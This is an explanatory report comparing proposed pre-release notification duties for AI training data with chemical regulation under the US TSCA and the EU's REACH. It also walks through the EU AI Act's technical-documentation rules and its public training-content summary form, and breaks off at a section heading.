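# Notifying regulators about AI training data before release: a comparison with chemical regulation under TSCA and REACH

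## What pre-release notification means and why chemicals are the comparison

Pre-release notification is a legal duty to give a public authority specified information about a product before it reaches the market. In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) requires companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before they make or import a new chemical. In the European Union, the REACH regulation requires companies to file a dossier on a chemical's properties, hazards and uses before they make or import a tonne or more of it a year. Some researchers have proposed a similar duty for AI developers, who would tell a government what data went into a model before releasing it.

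The proposal responds to a gap between what AI developers know about their training data and what outsiders know. A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts by running data through the model. The developer knows, at least in principle, what data it used. Outsiders see the finished model and whatever the developer publishes, which is usually not much. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, OpenAI ticks the top size band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and names a single dataset, the public web archive Common Crawl. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same size band and names the same archive. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a technical report of more than 200 pages,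 has about two paragraphs on training data.

Two audits suggest that these cases are typical. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 transparency questions and found an average of 40, compared with 58 the year before. Training data was among the most opaque topics. The averages are not strictly comparable because the index team rewrote the questions and added companies between the two editions, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI appear in both and each fell by 14 points or more. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 of the index's criteria, all about the first and largest stage of training. Models with downloadable weights but mostly undisclosed data and code met about five of the 24 on average. Developers gave a figure for the size of the data in 37 of the 41 releases, but an adequate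 breakdown by language in only two. Developers also do not reliably build on their earlier disclosures. Meta listed the data sources for its first Llama model by name, with the proportion drawn from each, but has given no equivalent list in its later reports.

### Four kinds of duty

Lawmakers who want to close this gap can choose among several instruments, which public debate often treats as the same. The instruments differ in who receives the information, when they receive it, and what happens if nobody responds.

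| Duty | Who receives the information | When | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A public authority | A set period before release | The developer may release when the period ends |
| Registration | A public authority, which keeps a standing database | Before release, with later updates | The developer may release once the entry is complete |
| Public disclosure | Anyone who cares to read it | Usually by the day of release | Nothing changes, since no reader has a duty to act |
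| Approval | A public authority | Before release | The developer may not release |

In practice, the most important difference between approval and notification is what happens when the agency does nothing. An understaffed agency that fails to act holds products back under an approval rule but lets them through under a notification rule. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* discusses the standard example of an approval rule, the US Food and Drug Administration's power to approve or refuse prescription drugs before they go into wide use. Notification gives an agency a head start, which is useful only if the agency can read the filing in time and has some power to object.

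Registration also counts as pre-release notification when developers must file before release. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would have to register the most capable models before deployment. Each entry would include the amount, type and provenance of the training data, the computing power used, the results of safety tests and several other details. The proposal rules out licensing, so the government would not decide whether a registered model could be sold. But developers who failed to register would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered.

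Real laws rarely fit neatly into one row of the table. TSCA began as notification in the strict sense, but Congress moved it a long way toward approval in 2016 by requiring EPA to reach a finding on each new chemical before manufacture could start. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues analyse disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate proposals for AI and conclude that the conventional categories are malleable. The three questions are therefore a better guide to what a bill does than its label.

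### How data gets into a model

"Training data" covers several kinds of material that are added at different times, so a notification duty written for only one kind would miss the rest.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting the next one. The text comes from public datasets, web pages the developer crawls itself, licensed archives, and often customers' use of the developer's products.

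The developer then fine-tunes the model on much smaller sets of worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text. Training also uses human feedback. People rank the model's answers, and the developer converts the rankings into a reward that training then increases. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes this procedure as aligning the model with human preferences. Anthropic hires workers through data-work platforms to rank answers, evaluate safety, and deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

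Reinforcement learning also works without human rankings. The developer sets tasks that a computer can score, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and the model learns from its own scored attempts. Any duty to list ingredients is hard to apply to this stage. A developer could hand over the tasks and scoring rules in advance, but the text the model learns from does not exist until training is under way.

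Synthetic data, which AI models generate, can enter at any of these stages. OpenAI made some of the data for GPT-6 Astra with three of its earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with specialised internal and third-party models. A full account of one model's training data therefore has to cover its predecessors' training data, some of which no outsider has ever seen.

Developers divide training into stages differently, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes the pipelines as increasingly elaborate. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists six main stages for Instella-MoE, a fully open model whose developers have released the data mixtures and a copy of the model from each stage. Stage-by-stage reporting is therefore technically possible. However, Instella-MoE is a research release that its developers wanted others to reproduce, and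 a company selling a leading model does not want that.

It is unclear which stage of training matters most to an overseer (any body outside the developer that judges a model's risk). heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, describes gains in capability as coming increasingly from post-training, meaning everything after pretraining. That would favour asking about the smaller, later datasets. However, Islam and Zaman cite experiments in which changes to pretraining altered a model's behaviour even when all later training was identical, and they conclude that describing the later stages cannot replace describing the first. The EU's summary form does not help much, because it sorts data by origin (public, licensed, crawled, user, synthetic, other) and not by stage. For example, OpenAI's work with experienced professionals, who wrote examples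 of real office tasks, appears in the form as two sentences under "other sources".

### Why chemicals

Several features of the chemical industry make it a natural place to look for precedents, though some of the parallels are stronger than others.

TSCA left more than 62,000 chemicals on the market without review, according to *TSCA Chemical Safety* (Bergeson and Engler, 2026). There are far fewer general-purpose AI models. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, counts 80 published EU summaries and 46 models for which the lab believes a summary is due but could find none. On numbers alone, a regulator of AI models has the easier job, but the difficulty is speed. The same tally includes four versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, from 4.7 to 5.5, released in quick succession.

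The maker of a new chemical also knows more about it than the state does, and is better placed to find out what is still unknown. REACH deals with this through the principle of "no data, no market", which makes the company pay to produce safety information. This difference in knowledge is the closest of the parallels with AI, because the developer holds the data, the training records and the unreleased versions of the model, and a government has to ask the developer for information about them.

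Harms from chemicals can take decades to show. American companies began selling polychlorinated biphenyls, a family of industrial coolants and insulators, around 1930, and Congress did not ban their manufacture until it passed TSCA. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers 2021) explains that Congress directed EPA to look for unreasonable risks across a chemical's whole life, from manufacture to disposal, and the history of these chemicals helps to explain why. Problems in training data also surface late, though over years rather than decades. Islam and Zaman recall that researchers recovered training examples, some containing personal information, from a model's outputs, and that an audit of one widely used web corpus found that its filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minority identities. The auditors could discover the filtering because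 the corpus was public, and nobody outside a company can run the same check on its private corpus.

Information about how products are made is valuable to both AI and chemical companies. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that, in the first filings under California's training-data law, OpenAI and Anthropic gave general descriptions and left out details of datasets that companies regard as commercially sensitive. Both companies also want a large say in what outside evaluators publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Chemical regulators have handled this concern for decades by accepting confidential filings.

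### Where the comparison breaks down

The most serious difference is that a list of training data does not identify a model the way a molecule's structure identifies a chemical. A chemist who knows the structure can estimate toxicity from similar chemicals that have been tested, and EPA relies on such estimates, as it explains in *About Using Predictive Models and Tools To Assess Chemicals under TSCA*. A list of training data is more like a list of the feedstocks that went into a reactor, without the temperature, timing or catalyst. The summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both list "Common Crawl", but that entry doesn't show which pages each company kept, how it filtered them or how heavily it weighted them. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that outsiders do not even know how the companies' own crawlers decide which pages to fetch. A model's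 weights correspond to molecular structure, but nobody has a dependable way to estimate a new model's hazards from those of similar models.

Chemical law has a closer match to the AI case in substances with no single formula, such as petroleum fractions and plant extracts. Under REACH, companies identify these by their source and the process that made them. A training-data filing that covered both sources and processing would be fairly similar, so the difference weakens the comparison but doesn't invalidate it.

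Unlike a registered molecule, a model also changes constantly. OpenAI collected the last of the data for GPT-6 Astra on 6 August 2026 and put the model on the EU market 28 days later, on 3 September. Under a 90-day notice rule like TSCA's, OpenAI would have had to file in early June, two months before the data was complete. The notice would have had to describe planned data and be corrected later. The company's summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so OpenAI can release a later version without a new account of its data.

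Finally, copying a model costs almost nothing. REACH sets its duties by tonnage because exposure to a chemical tends to rise with the quantity that companies make, but a model has no tonnage. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the copies cannot be recalled. This is a reason to act before release, since an authority that learns of a problem the day after publication may be unable to restrict the model.

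### Earlier uses of the comparison

Writers on AI have drawn the parallel with chemicals only in passing. The most direct treatment is a 2020 blog post by Leigh Dodds, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, which Dodds calls a thought experiment and not a well-researched proposal. Dodds suggests that companies building certain applications, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, should register their systems with standard documentation, test them by agreed methods and show that they are safe. Much of the post, however, is about REACH's rules for sharing test results among companies so that nobody repeats an animal experiment needlessly. Dodds hopes that similar rules would reduce duplicate data collection in AI, but concedes that the idea works only where several systems need similar data. The post does not discuss what a regulator would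 learn about a model's risks from its training data.

McKernon and colleagues give REACH one paragraph in a survey of registries that also covers food, drugs, nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. They use it to show that registration is a normal requirement in hazardous industries, but do not ask how well REACH has worked. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses REACH's distinction between scientific and product-oriented research to interpret how the EU AI Act treats research. None of these works tests the comparison against the record of chemical regulation, which contains most of the useful evidence.

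People who agree that outsiders know too little about training data disagree about the remedy. Some would have developers notify a regulator before release, much as chemical makers do. Others would have developers publish the information, so that copyright holders, researchers and customers can act on it without waiting for an agency. Sceptics of both approaches think training data is a poor guide to a model's behaviour and would have overseers test the finished model. They disagree on five points: what counts as a new model, how far trade secrets should limit what developers report, whether an agency could review what it received, what to do when information is missing or can't be checked, and how well training data predicts a model's behaviour. The last point matters most for safety. If training data is a poor predictor, a notification duty might still serve copyright and privacy, but it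 would do little to help a regulator identify a dangerous model.

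## How TSCA and REACH handle a new chemical

Under TSCA, a company describes a new chemical and EPA assesses the risk before manufacture begins. Under REACH, the company tests the chemical and assesses the risk itself, then submits a file to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which may or may not examine the work later.

### What a US company has to file

A company that invents a chemical first checks the TSCA Inventory, EPA's list of chemicals already in American commerce. If the chemical is not on the list, section 5 of the act requires the company to file a 90-day premanufacture notice (PMN). *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) comparison of American, Canadian and European law, lists what the notice contains: the chemical's identity, production process, expected volume, intended uses, likely exposure and releases, disposal methods and byproducts. The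 company has to state how many workers will handle the chemical, for how many hours a day and days a year, and how much will escape to air and water.

Most of this information is a forecast, since the company hasn't yet sold the chemical. Unless EPA attaches a condition, the forecast volume doesn't limit production, so a company that expected to make 20 tonnes a year may go on to make 200.

The duty to provide test data is weaker. The company must submit any health or environmental data that it possesses or controls, and describe any other data that it knows about or could reasonably find, but it does not have to run any tests. GAO found that companies generally have no test data when they file, so EPA staff estimate the hazards of most new chemicals from their structure.

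TSCA has no minimum quantity, so a company that plans to make even a few hundred kilograms of a new chemical for sale has to go to EPA. Small amounts made purely for research are exempt. At low volumes, the company can apply for a lighter review. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* describes this low-volume exemption, which covers production of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. Exemption applications make up more than half of the new-chemicals programme's submissions, and EPA decides on them within 30 to 60 days. Between June 2016 and April 2025, it granted 1,966 exemptions of all kinds and refused 358. A low-volume exemption covers only the company that applied for it, so a second manufacturer of the same chemical has to file separately.

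EPA can also reject a notice as invalid or incomplete, in which case the review does not proceed. It did this 157 times over the same period, compared with roughly 2,700 valid notices. In December 2024, EPA finalised amendments that specify in more detail what a complete notice must contain. EPA's *Reviewing New Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* lists their aims as protecting public health and making reviews more efficient and consistent.

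### When silence meant yes

For TSCA's first 40 years, EPA had 90 days to object, which it could extend to 180 for good cause. It could take no action, impose controls while the company produced test data, or ban the chemical until the data arrived. If EPA took no action, the company could start production when the period ended. The company then sent EPA a notice of commencement, and EPA added the chemical to the Inventory. After that, other companies could usually make the same chemical without filing anything.

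Under the original TSCA, EPA had to do more work to object to a new chemical than to stay silent. It could not restrict a chemical merely because it lacked the information to judge it. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would produce it in large quantities and that people or the environment would be substantially exposed.

Before 2016, most new chemicals reached the market without a formal EPA finding on their risks. EPA says it issued a risk determination on about 20% of submissions in that period and "dropped" the other 80% from further review. According to GAO, by June 2005 EPA had taken some action to reduce the risks of just over 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted, or about 11%. The two percentages cover different periods and count different things.

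Whether EPA's inaction was a failure depends on the reasons for it. EPA's staff did screen the notices, and many of the chemicals they dropped from review probably looked harmless to a competent chemist. Others may have gone through because the staff had too little data to support an objection. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart, because EPA did not have to give a reason for doing nothing. Any rule that requires only notification has this weakness. Under such a rule for AI models, once the waiting period ended, outsiders could not tell a model that the regulator had checked and found acceptable from one it had never reviewed.

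### The duty to make a finding

Since June 2016, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act has required EPA to make a finding on every notice. If EPA misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

The act allows five findings. EPA has to reach them on risk alone, without weighing the cost of restrictions or the chemical's economic benefits.

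| EPA's finding | What EPA must then do | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publish the finding | Start at once, even if the 90 days have not run out |
| The information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation | Issue an order under section 5(e) | Start on the order's terms, which may include testing first |
| The chemical may present an unreasonable risk | Issue an order under section 5(e) | Start on the order's terms, which may include testing first |
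| Production will be substantial, and so will release or human exposure | Issue an order under section 5(e) | Start on the order's terms |
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Issue an order under section 5(f) or write a rule | Start within strict limits, or not at all |

The second row shows the biggest change from the old law. Insufficient information is now enough by itself to require EPA to act, in cases where it previously could not. A company can still file a notice with no toxicity data, but it can no longer count on the lack of data to get the chemical through review.

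A typical section 5(e) order requires gloves or respirators, limits releases to water, or bars the company from exceeding a set cumulative volume until it has completed a specified study. Most are consent orders, which EPA drafts and the company signs, so a PMN often leads to negotiation. According to EPA, 81 of the 427 notices still open on 1 April 2025 were waiting for a company's signature. An order binds only the company that signed it, but EPA usually follows it with a rule that holds later manufacturers to similar terms.

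Since the 2016 act, EPA has rarely kept new chemicals off the market and has more often attached conditions to them. It completed 2,267 notices between the act and April 2025. It allowed 777 chemicals onto the market without restrictions and 1,001 with them, and companies withdrew another 466 notices. EPA prohibited the chemical or held it back until the company had tested it in only 23 cases, and a federal appeals court later vacated nine of those orders. Those 23 cases probably understate EPA's influence, because a company that expects a bad finding can withdraw its notice before EPA makes the finding.

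EPA must make a finding, but it has a great deal of discretion over which one. About three quarters of its findings in fiscal year 2019 allowed the chemical without restrictions, compared with fewer than a fifth in fiscal year 2023. EPA had changed its assumptions between those years under the same statute. In March 2021, for example, it announced that it would no longer assume workers wear protective equipment when no order requires it. A regulator that must reach a conclusion about every product will rely on assumptions like this one, and a new administration can change them without new legislation.

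### Registration under REACH

The EU adopted REACH in 2006. Article 5, titled "No data, no market", bars companies from making or selling an unregistered substance in the EU in quantities of one tonne or more a year. To register a substance, a company must submit a dossier covering the substance's identity, hazards, uses and safe handling, along with the results of required tests. The number of required tests rises with the tonnage the company makes or imports.

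| Tonnes a year | Main information the company must supply |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Physical and chemical properties; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; mutations in bacteria; short-term toxicity by mouth; effects on water fleas and algae; whether the substance breaks down readily |
| 10 or more | All of the above, plus a 28-day repeated-dose study, a screening study for effects on reproduction, further tests for genetic damage, short-term toxicity to fish, and a chemical safety report |
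| 100 or more | All of the above, plus a 90-day repeated-dose study, a study of effects on the developing fetus, long-term effects on aquatic life, and accumulation in organisms |
| 1,000 or more | All of the above, plus a developmental study in a second species, a larger reproduction study, and in some cases a cancer study |

Tonnage reflects likely exposure and what a company can afford to spend on testing, but it is a poor measure of danger. Under REACH, a company making 900 kilograms a year of a highly toxic substance does not have to register it, but one making 20 tonnes of a substance about as harmless as table sugar must provide a reproduction study or justify leaving it out. It could do so, for example, by showing that results from a similar substance apply.

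The chemical safety report, which REACH requires from 10 tonnes, is the company's own risk assessment. The company starts from the test results and works out a dose at which it expects no harm to people, known as the derived no-effect level. If the substance is hazardous, the company then describes each use, estimates the exposure and divides one by the other:

risk ratio = estimated exposure ÷ derived no-effect level

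If the ratio is below 1, the company may treat the risk as under control. Otherwise, it has to change the conditions of use, for instance by requiring ventilation, until the ratio falls below 1. It must apply these measures in its own plants and pass them on to customers in a safety data sheet. The company makes the same calculation for rivers, soil and other parts of the environment.

Companies that make the same substance have to register it together. A newcomer first asks ECHA whether anyone has already registered the substance. If so, the newcomer joins the existing registration, in which one company, the lead registrant, files the shared test data for all of them. The others pay a share of the cost, and REACH requires the split to be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. The main purpose of sharing data is to avoid repeating animal tests. The rules also prevent a second manufacturer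 from using the first one's studies without paying, at least for the first 12 years after submission.

ECHA then runs a largely automated completeness check, though staff look at some entries by hand. The software tests whether every required field has an entry and whether the company has paid its fee. Article 20 of REACH expressly excludes assessing the quality or adequacy of the data at this stage. If ECHA raises no objection within three weeks, the company may start production.

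Under REACH, a product still goes ahead if the authority says nothing, a default that Congress removed from TSCA in 2016. Unlike the old TSCA, REACH requires the company to produce the data first, and ECHA can examine it later.

### Checks after registration

One form of later examination is the compliance check, which ECHA may open on any dossier at any time to see whether the studies meet the legal requirements. If they don't, ECHA can order the company to supply what is missing. The check is usually the first time an official scientist reads the data critically, and many dossiers are never checked.

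REACH has one real case of prior review. A company that reaches 100 tonnes a year must send ECHA a testing proposal before running the larger animal studies, and ECHA decides whether the study is necessary. The reason is animal welfare, and the company may keep selling the substance in the meantime.

National authorities carry out a deeper investigation, called substance evaluation, on some substances that they suspect of posing a risk. CDX's *ECHA Publishes Draft Community Rolling Action Plan (CoRAP) for 2026-2028* lists 28 substances in the draft plan, 17 of them due for evaluation in 2026. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, so authorities evaluate only a small fraction of them.

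REACH also has two instruments for controlling dangerous substances, whether new or existing. Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or persist and build up in the body. For each substance on the authorisation list, the EU sets a sunset date, after which companies need specific permission to use it. The applicant must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. In February 2026, ECHA opened a consultation on adding four substances to the list, according to the compliance firm APA Engineering.

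To restrict a substance, the authorities must show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The European Commission can then ban it or limit particular uses across the EU, as it did with intentionally added microplastics in 2023. The Commission has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and had six more in their final stages in July 2026, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

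### Notice without tests, tests without review

The laws differ mainly in who has to investigate a new chemical. Under TSCA, a public official must review every new chemical, even if there are no test results. REACH requires a minimum set of test results above a tonne, but people may start using the substance before an official has read them.

Under TSCA, the likely error is a wrong estimate, made when EPA staff compare the new chemical with a tested relative that turns out to behave differently. REACH is more likely to produce a bad dossier, in which a company runs a weak study or understates exposure and nobody notices for years.

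According to GAO, Canada requires test data once a chemical's volume passes set thresholds, as REACH does, but also requires ministers to assess the data. For new chemicals sold in small amounts, Europe's rules were stricter before REACH. A company had to notify a national regulator once it marketed 10 kilograms of a new chemical, and normally waited 60 days for a response. REACH replaced that with a one-tonne threshold and a three-week check, but it also covered the far larger number of older chemicals that the previous rules had barely touched.

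A training-data notice modelled on the PMN would collect only what the developer already knows, such as the data's sources, their sizes and the filters applied, so a developer that had never examined its data could file a truthful but nearly empty notice. A rule modelled on REACH would require the developer to investigate, for instance by searching its data for medical records or instructions on growing pathogens, even if it had not planned to. REACH's approach, however, depends on tests that laboratories agree how to run, such as the 28-day rat study, and regulators have no equally settled list of tests for datasets.

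### One substance under both laws

Suppose a company wants to make a liquid additive that helps industrial paint spread evenly. It plans to make 50 tonnes a year in Ohio and another 50 tonnes a year in Germany. It has measured the additive's boiling point and solubility but has done no toxicity tests. The main concern is that workers will get the additive on their hands when they mix the paint.

In the United States, 50 tonnes is five times the limit for the low-volume exemption, so the company files a full PMN. It reports the structure, the process, the volume, the use in paint, the number of workers and the expected releases to water, and attaches its few measurements. EPA's chemists look for a similar chemical with good data. Suppose they find one that caused no harm to rats at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They estimate that a worker mixing paint with bare hands would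 take in 2 milligrams per kilogram a day. EPA then calculates a margin of exposure, which is the harmless dose divided by the estimated dose:

100 ÷ 2 = 50

EPA generally wants a margin of at least 100, which allows a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. The additive's margin is too small. If gloves block 95% of the exposure, the dose drops to 0.1 milligrams and the margin rises to 1,000, which is ample. The finding therefore depends on whether EPA assumes that workers will wear gloves. If it does, it can find that the additive is not likely to present an unreasonable risk and let the company start production. Otherwise, it finds that the additive may present such a risk and writes a consent order that requires gloves. The order might also require a 28-day study before total production passes a set amount. The company signs the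 order, starts production and sends EPA a notice of commencement within 30 days.

In Germany, the company first asks ECHA whether anyone has registered the additive. Nobody has, so it must pay for all the tests itself. At 50 tonnes these are the tests in the first two rows of the REACH table, and the company should allow a year or more to commission them and write up the results. Suppose the 28-day study also finds no harm at 100 milligrams. ECHA's guidance suggests dividing this figure by 4 for the difference in body size between rats and people, by 2.5 for other differences between the species, by 5 for differences among workers, and by 6 because a 28-day test is much shorter than a working life. Multiplied together, these factors come to 300:

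derived no-effect level = 100 ÷ 300 = 0.33 milligrams per kilogram a day

With bare hands the risk ratio is 2 ÷ 0.33, or about 6. With gloves it is 0.1 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.3. The company specifies gloves in its safety report and safety data sheet and submits the dossier. It can start three weeks later without any official having checked the arithmetic or the exposure estimate behind it.

On these figures, workers in both countries end up wearing gloves. The results differ if the additive is really ten times as toxic as its relative, making the harmless dose 10 milligrams instead of 100. The German study shows this, so the no-effect level falls to 0.033, the ratio with gloves rises to 3, and the company has to do more, perhaps by mixing the paint in a closed vessel. EPA, working from the relative, still calculates a margin of 1,000 when the true one is 100. It will find out only if its order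 required a study.

Now suppose the company underestimates the exposure from bare hands, at 0.2 milligrams instead of 2. In Germany, the ratio is then 0.6 and the safety report doesn't require gloves. The dossier passes the completeness check because every field has an entry, and the mistake stands until somebody opens a compliance check. In Ohio, EPA would probably catch the mistake because its staff make their own exposure estimates.

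If German output rises to 150 tonnes, the company has to update its registration and propose the 90-day and developmental studies to ECHA. If output in Ohio triples, the company has no new obligations to EPA unless its order set a production limit. A competitor that wants to make the additive in Germany must join the registration and pay part of the testing costs. In Ohio, the competitor can begin once it has confirmed that the additive is on the Inventory, provided it follows any rule that EPA issued after the order.

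### Pending changes to both laws

Congress may revise TSCA again. Committees in both houses published drafts early in 2026, but as of March no member had formally introduced either one, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Wiley. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reports that the Senate draft concentrates on how EPA decides about new chemicals and would extend by 20 years EPA's power to charge companies fees. That power was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap spending law signed on 2 September extended it (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026).

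The European Commission has given up on a full revision of REACH for now. It announced the revision in October 2020, with plans to improve the compliance of registration dossiers and require registration of polymers, which are currently exempt. It then postponed the proposal several times. According to The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality-control body, rejected a first version on 26 September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not reopen the regulation. Roswall argued that doing so would be unhelpful when companies need certainty, and the German chemical industry association welcomed the decision (Ranger, 2026, *EU REACH regulation*).

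The Commission can still amend REACH's technical annexes through comitology, a procedure that involves a committee of national officials but no full legislative vote. The annexes list the tests required for each tonnage tier, so the Commission can change testing requirements this way. The National Law Review notes that the Commission could still raise the data requirements for substances made in low tonnages. New duties such as polymer registration no longer appear to be under consideration.

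Another candidate is the mixture assessment factor, which would correct for the fact that REACH assesses substances one at a time while people encounter many at once. In its simplest form, it would multiply each substance's risk ratio, so a factor of 5 would raise the invented additive's ratio with gloves from 0.3 to 1.5, and the company would have to tighten its controls. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, reports that the Commission's environment department highlighted research in favour of such a factor in August, but the Commission has not said whether it will propose one.

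The Commission has also promised stronger enforcement, which inspection results suggest is needed. The Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for environment ministers, cites 2,603 inspections in 29 countries. One in three of the substances in imported mixtures lacked the registration required under REACH's "no data, no market" rule.

On 19 November 2026, EU ministers approved a separate package that simplifies the rules on chemical labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers and postpones the revised labelling rules to 2030 (The Brussels Times, *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety*, 2026). The package does not revise REACH's registration system, and as of early December 2026 the Commission has made no new proposal to do so.

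## Training-data duties in force and proposed

Most AI training-data laws differ from TSCA and REACH in who receives the information. In the EU and California, developers publish a description of their training data, and no official has to examine it before the model goes on sale. The EU also requires a fuller account, which the developer keeps on file until a regulator requests it. China's rules are closest to the chemical laws, because companies there file information with a regulator before they launch a chatbot.

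### The file kept for the AI Office

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as large language models. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers, the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Providers must record where their training data came from, how they obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, and how many data points there are. They must also describe any checks for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases, explain their training methods and main design choices, and state how much computing power they used.

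An overseer would learn much more from a file like this than from a list of data sources, because the file also covers processing. But the annex requires only as much detail as suits the model's size and risk, so two providers could comply with very different amounts of detail.

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text of the provision, the provider hands over the file only when a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, requests it. The AI Office has no duty to request it before release, or ever. By contrast, EPA receives a premanufacture notice without having to ask for it. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps providers comply with the act, also requires disclosure only on request. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, and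 only when they strictly need the information for their own supervision.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and architecture, does not have to write the file unless the model is powerful enough to count as posing "systemic risk". For exempt models, the public summary is the only account of training data that the act requires.

### The public summary, field by field

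Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider, including open-source developers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| Part of the form | What the provider enters |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name and contact details, plus an EU representative if the company is based elsewhere |
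| 1.2 Model | Name and version, date of EU release, and any existing model it was built from |
| 1.3 Data as a whole | Types of media, the size of each within one of three bands, kinds of content, languages, and the month of the latest data |
| 2.1 Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the others |
| 2.2.1 Licensed datasets | Whether the provider has licences from rights-holders, and for which media |
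| 2.2.2 Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are already public knowledge, otherwise a general description |
| 2.3 Scraped data | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers, dates of collection, types of website, and a list of the sites that supplied the most content |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products |
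| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether the provider used any, which commercially available models generated it, and a description of any other models that did |
| 2.6 Other sources | A narrative description, for example of digitised books or examples that the provider paid people to write |
| 3.1 Copyright opt-outs | How the provider respected rights-holders who had refused permission for text and data mining |
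| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of how the provider kept out or removed material that is illegal in the EU |
| 3.3 Other processing | Optional |

The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It leaves out material that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from it.

Several entries are less informative than they look. The middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a provider that used 2 billion tokens and one that used 9 trillion would tick the same box. Providers do not have to say what share of the data came from each source. They have to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. A provider that trained on 20 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only the datasets above 600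 billion tokens, and could cover a 500-billion-token archive of medical forums with a general description.

For scraped data, the provider lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each, but not the individual pages it used. Small and medium-sized companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a rights-holder asks about a domain that is not on the list, the Commission recommends that the provider answer, but the provider may refuse.

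The form requires the most detail about public material and the least about licensed and private material. The Commission says this protects trade secrets, and that rights-holders who have signed a licence already know their material is being used. These reasons are sensible for helping copyright owners, the aim the Commission discusses first. They work less well for an overseer concerned with dangerous capabilities, who might care most about a specialised private dataset in, say, virology. A provider could describe that dataset in a few general words.

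The section on data processing has the same problem. Providers must describe how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda. But if a provider filtered out legal scientific papers because they might help someone make a weapon, it would not have to say so in the summary.

The provider must publish the summary by the day it releases the model in the EU, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it keeps training the model on new data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve.

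The AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the data. This resembles ECHA's completeness check on a REACH dossier, except that ECHA checks every dossier before the company may start production, while the AI Office can check a summary at any time after release or not at all. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

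### A notice about computing power

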